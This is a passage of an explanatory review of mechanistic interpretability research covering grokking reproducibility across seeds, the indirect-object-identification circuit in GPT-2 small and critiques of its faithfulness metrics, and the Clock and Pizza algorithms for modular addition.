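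The strongest challenge to the algorithm's generality came from changing the attention, which led some networks to learn a different procedure called Pizza. A network can therefore add correctly and show periodic structure internally without following the steps that Nanda and colleagues described.

### Hundreds of seeds on a smaller network

The 2023 paper shows five seeds for its main setting, and all five grokked. Five runs are too few to establish the rate precisely. If only 55 per cent of runs grokked, five in a row would still occur about one time in twenty. Ootani, in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (July 2026), measured the rate directly on a much smaller network, using up to 300 seeds for one comparison.

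Ootani started from a published two-layer transformer with 11,856 parameters that had been trained briefly on web text and had learned almost nothing from it. He trained copies on arithmetic problems written as text, such as "7+5=" with the answer 2 for addition modulo 10. Some tasks combined four digits, as in (a·b + c·d) mod 10. No modulus was larger than 10, so every answer was a single digit. He counted a run as grokked if its best accuracy on unseen examples reached 70 per cent, and reported the share of seeds that met this threshold.

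For networks trained on 80 per cent of the pairs in addition modulo 10, that share depended heavily on weight decay. It was 20 per cent with no weight decay, 27 per cent at 0.01, 90 per cent at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. The paper gives ten seeds for each setting, which cannot produce 27 per cent, but the figure matches a larger experiment in which 81 of 300 seeds succeeded. Either way, the claim "this network groks modular addition" cannot be judged true or false until someone specifies the weight decay.

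Early results had suggested three striking conclusions to Ootani, and he overturned all of them.

The first story was that the network had reached the limit of what it could learn. When trained on about 8 per cent of the possible inputs, it failed to learn (a·b + c·d) mod 10 with any of ten seeds. Trained on 40 per cent, the same network learned the task almost perfectly. Ootani groups this with the other two as a misleading single-run story, but it was based on ten seeds, and a change in the training conditions showed it was wrong.

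The second concerned threads, the parallel streams into which a processor divides its work. Changing the number of threads changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. An early comparison seemed to show success falling from 95 to 55 per cent. Ootani then ran 300 seeds with one thread and again with four, keeping the data, batch order and initial weights the same within each pair. With one thread 74 seeds grokked, and with four 81 did, a difference well within chance. Yet 49 seeds changed their outcome, with 28 grokking only on four threads and 21 only on one. The accuracy of one of these seeds went from 80 per cent to zero.

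The third was that graphics processors suppress grokking, with a success rate of 45 per cent against 95 per cent on an ordinary processor. Over 100 paired seeds, the totals were 85 and 86 successes. Nineteen seeds succeeded on one processor but failed on the other, though this count ranged from 8 to 23 when Ootani changed the accuracy threshold. Rounding differences were enough to change the outcome of some runs even when the seed was the same. A researcher with one run on each machine could easily have published an effect that does not exist.

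These results are most relevant to the 2023 statements about when grokking happens. Nanda later called grokking a fragile state that requires the settings to be just right, and Ootani's rates quantify that fragility in another network. The results also qualify the claim that regularisation is necessary, since two of ten seeds succeeded without weight decay.

The comparison is loose, however, because the criteria differ. Nanda and colleagues required a long gap between fitting the training data and generalising, so they did not count networks that generalised at once, as theirs did when trained on at least 60 per cent of the pairs. Ootani required only 70 per cent accuracy on unseen examples. In the addition runs he plotted, training accuracy was never far ahead of test accuracy, so some of his successes might not have qualified as grokking under the 2023 criterion.

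Ootani also looked for the circle. He trained 42 networks each on addition modulo 7 and modulo 10, and measured how strongly the digit embeddings concentrated on single frequencies. That concentration had almost no relation to how well a network generalised. The networks that generalised had more periodic outputs, but Ootani points out that this is partly true by definition, because the right answers are periodic.

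The missing circle counts against a strong version of the 2023 account, in which every network that generalises stores its numbers as clean waves. The dropout networks in the 2023 appendix had already weakened that version. The missing circle does not show that Ootani's networks use another algorithm, since he did not trace their full circuits. Their embeddings also had only 16 dimensions, compared with 128 in the 2023 networks, and they had to distinguish at most ten digits.

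The 2026 study does not test the explanation of the original network, and the ablation results for that network hold even if other runs rarely succeed. The study also does not test the three phases, because Ootani did not compute restricted or excluded loss. He leaves open whether larger networks are equally sensitive to rounding. Repeating the 2023 experiment with a few hundred seeds would show how often that network groks, and counting the key frequencies in each run that groks would show how much the algorithm varies.

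## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain one behaviour of a network trained on ordinary text. Unlike a network trained only on modular addition, such a network uses the same weights for many behaviours. They chose GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and a task simple enough to state as a rule. ICLR accepted the paper for its 2023 conference after a reviewer had objected to how it defined the task and measured success. Later researchers found that the score of the circuit proposed in the paper also depended heavily on how it was tested.

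### One sentence and one score

The model must predict the word that follows "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". "Mary" is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and "John" is the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences by filling 15 templates with common first names, places and objects. The subject's name came first in some sentences and the indirect object's in others.

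Their main metric was the logit difference:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive value means the model assigns the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable. The right name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of the sentences, but its average probability was only 49 per cent because many other words could come next.

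### A circuit of 26 attention heads

The proposed rule is to find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues attributed this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted those 26 into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
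| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copied information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
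| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes a head's influence only along chosen paths. They then checked what each class did. For example, when they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

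The S-inhibition heads turned out to carry two signals, one for which name was repeated and one for where it had first appeared. Wang and colleagues reversed each signal separately. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, so the model still preferred "Mary". Reversing the position signal took it to −0.99, and the model preferred "John". A simple sum described the results well:

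logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it refers to an unrelated name. The model relied more on the repeated name's position than on the name itself.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by replacing the activity of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences that had the same grammar but three different names. In earlier versions of the work, they averaged over the task's own sentences, in which one name always repeats. Those averages still encoded the repetition, so ablating the heads that detect it misleadingly seemed to have little effect on performance.

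**Faithfulness** is measured by the gap between the circuit's average logit difference and the full model's. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's 3.56. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, had a gap of only 0.1. Anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have preferred the simpler circuit, although it omits heads that the model can use.

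**Completeness** addresses this problem. If the circuit C includes everything in the model M that matters, removing the same set of heads K from both should affect them equally:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference. The backup heads show why the test is needed. Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. There are too many possible sets to try them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small scores, but a search designed to find bad cases reached a score of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The 13-head circuit did about as badly in this search, though random sets were enough to expose its gaps.

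**Minimality** requires every head to matter in at least one situation. For each head, *Interpretability in the Wild* looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing this one as well changed the score. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference. That threshold is low, and two of the backup heads passed by moving the score only from 0.45 to 0.41. The test also ignores the direction of the change, so one name mover passed even though removing it after the other two raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

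The circuit therefore passed an easy version of each test but failed the hardest completeness test, as the authors acknowledged. They were also cautious about generalising. They compared the study to work on model organisms in biology and expected the phenomena they described, though not necessarily this exact circuit, to appear more widely.

### What the reviewer noticed

A researcher who helped with the rebuttal later described the review in a public assessment of the paper. By this account, the authors originally defined the task as completing sentences like the example with "Mary", and a critical reviewer pointed out that they had not measured this. A model that gives "Mary" a probability of 3 per cent and "John" 0.1 per cent has a logit difference of about 3.4, close to GPT-2 small's average, but it would rarely write "Mary". The researcher recalled that the authors clarified the definition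 only near the end of the process, thanks to this reviewer. The preprint of November 2022 still has the original wording in its introduction.

The same reviewer replied to the rebuttal and questioned the use of the mean logit difference. The conference's programme chairs asked for a stronger, more critical discussion of limitations and for changes throughout the text to justify its claims or avoid overstating them. The researcher said that the process considerably toned down several other strong claims and improved their opinion of academic peer review.

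The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* also differs between versions. The one on ICLR's page gives 28 heads and says the task "requires logical reasoning", while the preprint's gives 26 and lacks that phrase. It is unclear from these differences alone whether a reviewer prompted them.

### How an average can hide the errors

To illustrate the reviewer's point about the metric, suppose a model and a proposed circuit produce these logit differences on four sentences.

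| Sentence | Model | Circuit | Circuit minus model | Circuit as % of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 350 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | −5 | −25 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 200 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | −3 | 40 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 141 |

The two means are equal because the circuit's positive and negative errors cancel out, which makes the circuit look perfectly faithful. But the average size of the errors is (5 + 5 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 4, which is larger than the model's own average score. The circuit is far off on every sentence, and on the second it scores the wrong name higher.

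The researcher who described the review agreed that the circuit does poorly on the absolute measure, but still defended the mean, arguing that the aim is to explain why the model does well, which doesn't require reproducing the noise in its answers. The researcher conceded that someone who wants to understand the model's failures needs more than the mean. The mean is a reasonable way to test the claim "these heads account for the model's average preference", but it can't test the broader claim "these heads carry out the task", which covers individual sentences.

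Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the circuit on individual sentences and found a wide range, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. They concluded that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not for many single sentences. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences first and then taken a percentage. When Miller and colleagues took a percentage for each sentence and then averaged, the score was substantially higher, as in the last column of the invented example.

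*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out another weakness of logit difference, which is that a circuit's value can be higher or lower than the full model's. A researcher who looks for the circuit with the largest logit difference can therefore choose one that behaves unlike the model. KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, avoids this because it is never negative.

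### The same circuit under other ablations

Miller and colleagues also varied the ablation method. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as heads connected by particular routes (edges), but had tested it by ablating whole heads (nodes). When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, at the token positions the circuit specified, the median score rose well above 100 per cent. They considered this worrying because this test most closely matched the original hypothesis. The score generally fell when they replaced activity with values from another sentence instead of an average, or when they ablated at every token position. Using more sentences to compute the averages raised the score.

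The original figure of 87 per cent thus depends on both the circuit and the method used to test it. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit if they had chosen another method.

The same problem occurs in a toy model, so the untidiness of real language models cannot be its only cause. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training it. For each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero removes the information and breaks the program, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. If its value is instead copied from another input, nothing changes and the connection can be left out. The two methods therefore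 give different circuits for the same known program, and each circuit is correct for its method.

Circuit size depends on a similar choice, the level of faithfulness required. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counted how many edges a standard model and an adversarially trained model (one trained on inputs designed to cause mistakes) each needed to reach a given level of faithfulness on this task.

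| Faithfulness required | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70 per cent faithfulness the standard model appears to have the smaller circuit, but at 95 per cent its circuit is eight times as large as the other model's. By the paper's criterion, anything below 85 per cent is too unfaithful to count as a circuit.

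### Causal scrubbing

The original paper tested whether the right heads were in the circuit. It tested less strictly how those heads interact, because ablating everything outside the circuit still lets the heads inside it affect one another through routes the explanation omits. *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a stricter method. The researcher states which paths through the network matter, and an algorithm ablates the activity everywhere else. If the stated paths are enough, the behaviour should persist.

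Variengien, who helped discover the circuit, applied this method to it. He gave the paths in the circuit the correct sentence and all other paths a sentence from the same template with randomly chosen names. In his first experiment, he let every path of the circuit pass through the MLPs (the layers of neurons between the attention layers), because explaining them was outside the paper's scope. The logit difference fell to 1.85, about 50 per cent of the original, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. In the second, he allowed only direct interactions between the circuit's heads, apart from some paths through the first MLP. The logit difference fell to 22 per cent of the original, with a standard deviation of 64 percentage points.

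These results suggest that the circuit omits much of what the model uses. They cannot be compared directly with the original 87 per cent, because several things changed at once. Restricting the routes is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Miller and colleagues' edge ablations also restricted them and scored above 100 per cent when they used averages. Passing the test would not have proved the circuit correct, because causal scrubbing can miss important errors in a hypothesis.

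The reviewers could not have asked for causal scrubbing because, according to the researcher who helped with the rebuttal, the circuit itself inspired the method, which did not exist when the authors ran their experiments. The authors had already found evidence of incompleteness with their own search, and scrubbing added an estimate of how much of the behaviour the stated paths could support. Later work also revealed the sensitivity to different ablations, but the reviewer had needed only the paper to identify the problems with the task definition and the mean.

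### Changing the sentences

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence in which John gives something away. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent on the usual sentences. As a control, they added a sentence that repeated "John" instead. The error rate then fell slightly, to 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

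This is a successful prediction, though the authors admitted that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. The result also shows that the three-step rule doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour. When both names repeat, discarding repeated names leaves no answer, yet the model still preferred the right one more than three-quarters of the time.

GPT-2 small's performance on the usual sentences is less uniform than the average suggests. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) ran the model on all 9 million sentences that fit one order of the names in the original templates, and found that it fails the task for a significant fraction of the names, including "Lisa". The study examined the model's answers and not its heads, so it does not show that the circuit is wrong, but it does limit the claim that GPT-2 small can do the task.

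Miller and colleagues also found the circuit consistently more faithful when the subject's name came first. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) broke the model's activity into finer features than whole heads. It largely confirmed the original circuit but found subtle differences between the mechanisms for the two name orders. The original authors had thought that each template might use a slightly different circuit, and that theirs was the one most active across the whole set. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) takes this idea further by looking for circuits in individual prompts.

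### Other sizes, training stages and architectures

The original paper studied one trained model and listed this as a limitation. It also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family, and again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the answer. But some of these heads did not attend to the two names, which suggested a more complex process.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium, with the same main steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others inhibit attention to it, and mover heads copy the remaining name. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to all the names, possibly to hedge against mistakes, whereas the only active one in GPT-2 medium seemed to push down the subject's name specifically. Weak universality predicts this combination of a shared algorithm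 and different details. The study also found that part of the circuit is a more general procedure for copying an item from a list of options, so the label "indirect object identification" is too narrow for those heads.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) studied this task over the course of training, using Pythia, a family of openly available language models of different sizes. Each model has 154 saved checkpoints, from its untrained state to step 143,000. Models of different sizes tended to learn this and other tasks after training on about the same number of tokens. That result concerns the models' behaviour, and the paper includes only a brief check, in an appendix, that their circuits for this task resembled the one in GPT-2 small.

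*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) separates the effects of size and model family by comparing three Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and three Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion). It attributes differences in how localised their circuits are more to architecture than to size. It also tests the models on repeated random tokens, because a pattern that also appears there is unlikely to be specific to names. If the conclusion about architecture holds, agreement among several sizes of one model family is weak evidence about other families.

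The largest change of architecture was to Mamba, a recurrent state space model without attention heads. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted the existing methods to it and partly reverse-engineered how it does the task. They found evidence that layer 39 is a bottleneck, that convolutions in this layer (operations that combine neighbouring tokens) shift information about each name one position forward, and that the layer's state stores the names linearly. They then identified a circuit using an automated search that tracked edges by token position. They present this work as initial evidence that circuit methods work on Mamba. It does not establish that Mamba discards repeated names as GPT-2 small does. A full comparison would have to explain how Mamba detects the repetition and uses it to choose between the stored names.

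## Clock and Pizza: modular addition when the attention is changed

Modular addition allows a cleaner comparison than the one between GPT-2 and Mamba, which are both only partly understood, because Nanda and colleagues had already traced one network's algorithm from input to output. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues changed the attention in such a network and found that many of the resulting networks added numbers in a different way. An overlapping group of researchers has since argued, in two papers, that both kinds of network share one algorithm. The dispute is partly about the networks and partly about how much detail the word "algorithm" should cover.

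### Learned and constant attention

An attention head normally uses the tokens themselves to compute how much information each token receives from the others. This lets a network multiply, because an amount that depends on one number can scale information about another. The Clock algorithm suits such a network because it adds two angles using products such as cos(wa) cos(wb).

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and compared two of them in detail. Model B had ordinary learned attention, while Model A's attention weights were constant, so its heads could add information about the two numbers but not multiply it. Model A's nonlinear computation therefore happened in its ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Both networks placed the 59 numbers on circles, as Nanda and colleagues' network had done, so examining the embeddings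 alone would not distinguish them.

The outputs distinguish Model A from Model B. In the Clock formula, the logit for a candidate answer c is cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals 1 for the right answer whatever a and b are. But Model A's logit for the right answer clearly depended on a − b, while Model B's did not.

### Adding two points without multiplying

Suppose a network places a and b on a circle at angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/59 and k is the frequency. Model A cannot multiply their coordinates, but it can average them. The midpoint of the two points is

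midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

The part in brackets is a direction at half the angle the network needs. The factor in front sets the midpoint's distance from the centre, and if it is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre.

On a clock face, 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both make 5, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction halfway between 2 and 3. The pair 8 + 9 makes 17, which is also 5 on a clock, and its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, halfway between 8 and 9. All the pairs that make 5 have midpoints on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the circle, which give the Pizza algorithm its name.

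To read off the answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, because for any angle t

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides are equal at multiples of 45 degrees and never differ by more than about 0.17. Adding half a turn to t changes the signs of cos t and sin t but not their absolute values. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

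If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| gives roughly cos(w(a+b)), and |x + y|/√2 − |x − y|/√2 gives roughly sin(w(a+b)), each multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The network compares this result with every candidate c, just as the Clock does, and the logit becomes

logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock formula with one extra factor. The trained networks combined absolute values in a more complicated way than the two-term version above, but Zhong and colleagues showed that the factor arises more generally, because any weighted sum of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb that treats a and b alike equals cos(w(a−b)/2) times something that depends only on a + b. They therefore identify a Pizza by this factor in its outputs rather than by a particular circuit.

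### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

The factor also weakens the algorithm when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre whatever they add up to. On a clock face, 1 + 7 makes 8 and 2 + 8 makes 10, but both midpoints are at the centre, so a network that uses only the midpoint cannot distinguish the two sums.

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. When a − b = 29, the factor at k = 1 is |cos(29π/59)|, about 0.03, so this frequency barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones. The frequency k = 2 compensates because doubling the frequency brings the two points almost together, making the factor |cos(58π/59)|, about 1.0. When a − b = 15, the factor at k = 2 is about 0.03, but the factor at k = 1 is about 0.70.

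Model A's three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Putting these into the formula shows that their gaps fall in different places.

| a − b | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle in the embeddings. Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it dropped to zero at specific values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4 per cent. In a footnote, they report 99.7 per cent for the three main circles without explaining the difference. Model B reached 100 per cent with three circles. With only one, its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

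Model A also had three other circles, each at twice the frequency of a main one, like k = 2 in the example. On a doubled circle the midpoint already lies along the full angle w(a+b), so the network needs no absolute values. Each doubled circle adds −cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c)) to the logit, which helps most when a and b are opposite on the main circle. When a = b it lowers the right answer's logit, but the main circle contributes most in that case. The three doubled circles alone gave only 16.7 per cent accuracy. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they form early in training to compensate where the main circles are weak, and that weight decay later reduces their role.

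When each main circle was isolated, the Pizza formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in Model A's logits. The Clock formula, though wrong for this model, still explained about 75 per cent. It had fitted some of Nanda and colleagues' dropout networks no better than that, so a fit of that size can't rule out a Pizza.

### Two measures for sorting networks

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues turned the two differences between Models A and B into numbers.

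Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the logit for an answer c responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. In a network that uses only the sum of the embeddings, the two responses are the same. In the Clock, they generally differ because the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b's. The measure is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients (the lists of responses) over 100 random choices of a, b and c. A value of 1, or 100 per cent, means that the gradients always point in the same direction.

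Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of right answers:

q = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

Spread here means standard deviation. If the difference a − b completely determines the logit, the logits of pairs that share a difference have no spread and q is 0. If the difference carries no information about the logit, q is close to 1.

| | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (learned attention) |
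|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues report that distance irrelevance typically ranges from 0 to 0.4 for a Pizza and from 0.4 to 1 for a Clock. When distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity disagree, they identify a Pizza by its low distance irrelevance and use high gradient symmetricity only to rule out a Clock.

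### From constant to learned attention

Models A and B are two ends of a scale. To study the networks in between, Zhong and colleagues replaced each head's attention matrix M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where every entry of J is 1. The attention rate α is 0 for constant attention and 1 for fully learned attention. They trained one-layer transformers with attention rates drawn at random from this range, first at a fixed width of 128 and then at widths from 32 to 512.

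At low attention rates the networks were mostly Pizzas, and at high rates mostly Clocks. Wider networks remained Pizzas up to higher attention rates, and the boundary was almost a straight line on a plot of attention rate against width. The authors attribute this to extra width helping the linear layers more than it helps attention, since each attention weight is still a single number. Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids that use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

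The position of the boundary also depends on the thresholds the researchers chose for the measures. They fitted it by testing whether gradient symmetricity exceeded 98 per cent and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6. A network with a distance irrelevance of 0.5 would count as a Clock by the typical ranges but as a Pizza by the 0.6 threshold.

More seriously, the plot leaves out most of the networks because it includes only those with circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues counted an embedding as circular if its four main components closely matched pure waves. Among one-layer transformers that reached 100 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs, 34 per cent met this standard. With two, three and four layers, the shares were about 10, 12 and 6 per cent. The standard is strict, so some of the excluded networks may have been partly circular. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a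 looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for later study.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports on networks with no attention. Networks with one hidden layer behaved very differently depending on whether they received the sum of the two embeddings or the embeddings joined end to end. Those given joined embeddings were more likely to be non-circular, and their distance irrelevance was generally very high. The contrast remained when the two numbers had separate embeddings that were still added.

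These results are evidence against assuming that every small network that learns modular addition uses the algorithm Nanda and colleagues found. The results don't show that they misread their own network, which had learned attention, like Model B. Their cautious phrase "some variation" might still cover the Pizza algorithm, since both algorithms place numbers on circles and combine several frequencies.

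### One algorithm at a more abstract level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., NeurIPS 2025) tries to give a single description of the Clock and the Pizza. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 14. For example, 14 is the only number in that range that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

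A neuron that responds in waves can do this kind of narrowing. In addition modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and the rest of that set, which is called a coset. Because 67 is prime, no wave repeats exactly within the numbers modulo 67. But at frequency 11, the numbers 0, 6 and 12 are still neighbours on the circle, each 1/67 of a turn from the next, so a neuron responds to them almost equally.

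McCracken and colleagues call a run of neighbours like this an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and several frequencies together identify the right number. The frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network ruled out each other's wrong answers in this way.

The authors began with a narrower hypothesis, that networks trained on composite moduli would learn the exact theorem. The networks favoured frequencies that divide the modulus, but often learned only one of these alongside others that do not divide it. The neurons for both kinds of frequency looked and behaved alike, so the authors widened the definition to include both.

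They tested the account on transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, networks made only of layers of neurons) with one to four layers. The transformers had either constant or learned attention, and the tests also varied the seed, width, training settings and modulus. In the first layer, the input to almost every neuron was close to a sum of two waves of the same frequency:

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ_a) + cos(wb + φ_b)

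The phases φ_a and φ_b shift each wave. The authors call a neuron with this form a simple neuron. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, test accuracy stayed at 100 per cent over a wide range of training settings. The formula worked in every layer of the MLPs but only in the first layer of the transformers, because neurons in their later layers also contained waves in a + b, the kind of term that the Clock produces.

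Nanda and colleagues had fitted products of waves to their neurons, which seems to contradict the simple neuron model. The difference may come partly from where the researchers measured. McCracken and colleagues fitted the input to the ReLU, and applying a ReLU to a sum of waves creates products of waves in the output.

The remainder-theorem account is intended as a template. The authors compare it to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement in different ways, and they write that a network's features "can be computed by very different pizza or clock circuits". At this level of abstraction, the account does not contradict Zhong and colleagues' description of the two circuits.

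### How many frequencies a network needs

The account makes a prediction that the Clock and Pizza descriptions do not. The number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus n, which mathematicians write as O(log n). McCracken and colleagues supposed that a network picks m frequencies at random and adds their cosines with equal weight, which gives the right answer a score of m. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores lower by more than δm if

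m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, a probability of 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so five frequencies are enough. The right answer then scores 5, and every wrong answer scores less than 4.5. For n = 5,900, the right-hand side is about 8.4, so a modulus a hundred times as large needs only nine frequencies.

The theorem shows that this many frequencies are enough, but not that training will find them or that a network with fewer must fail. According to the paper, a single frequency can solve the task with a poor margin, but networks rarely learned that solution.

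They tested the prediction by counting frequencies in both types of transformer and in MLPs, using moduli that spanned several orders of magnitude and included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well, which supports the predicted rate of growth across architectures.

The prediction holds only for some architectures. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns about n/2 frequencies, or 29 for addition modulo 59. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces this to a few. McCracken and colleagues could reliably produce this change but did not know why it happens. A claim about how many frequencies neural networks in general learn would therefore be wrong, even for this one task.

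### A disc in both networks

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, which ICLR accepted for its 2026 conference, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that constant and learned attention lead to equivalent representations. If so, the two kinds of network already match at the stage where the Clock and the Pizza are supposed to differ.

The argument starts from simple neurons. If a neuron's two phases are equal, a trigonometric identity turns its formula into

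N(a, b) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

Every such neuron at a given frequency depends on the same two numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. Plotting the neurons' inputs for all pairs gives a disc. If the two phases are unrelated, the neurons depend on four numbers (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb), and the plot is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case in the theorem produces the circle of a pure Clock, where all pairs with the same sum would land on one point.

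The most direct test used the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. At the frequencies shown for the Pizza and Clock models, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed a disc in both models. The Clock model's neurons were also most active when a and b were close, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza. In an MLP that joined the two embeddings end to end, four directions each accounted for about a quarter of the variation, as they would for a torus.

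Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 59. The main text reports 703 networks across four architectures, but the appendix reports 703 of each, or 2,812 in total. For every neuron, they recorded which pair (a, b) activated it most. When the phases are equal, that pair lies on the diagonal where a = b. They compared the architectures using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. The appendix gives these distances.

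| Architectures compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 |
| MLP with added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 |
| MLP with added embeddings and learned attention | 0.124 |
| Learned attention and MLP with joined embeddings | 0.172 |
| Constant attention and MLP with joined embeddings | 0.199 |
| The two MLPs | 0.289 |

The two types of attention are the closest pair, and the main text gives an even smaller distance for them (0.024). Their distributions are similar, but the difference is still statistically significant.

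To study deeper networks, the authors estimated Betti numbers for networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 seeds for each model. Betti numbers count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed spaces in a shape. They are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. With either type of attention, the first layer mostly formed discs, and later layers formed discs or circles. In the networks with joined embeddings, the shape changed directly from a torus to a circle. The software sometimes reported a disc in the logits as well, but in every case the authors checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

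### Where the accounts conflict

The accounts do conflict on the geometry of the first layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take the Clock to mean that attention finishes adding the angles before the neurons receive any input. The disc in the published Clock model is strong evidence against that version, because Zhong and colleagues themselves chose that network as typical.

A disc at the neurons' input is weaker evidence against the original account. Nanda and colleagues attributed the products to the attention heads and neurons together, so their algorithm requires the angle sum only after the neurons have computed their outputs. The algorithm would be compatible with a disc before the neurons and a circle later in the network.

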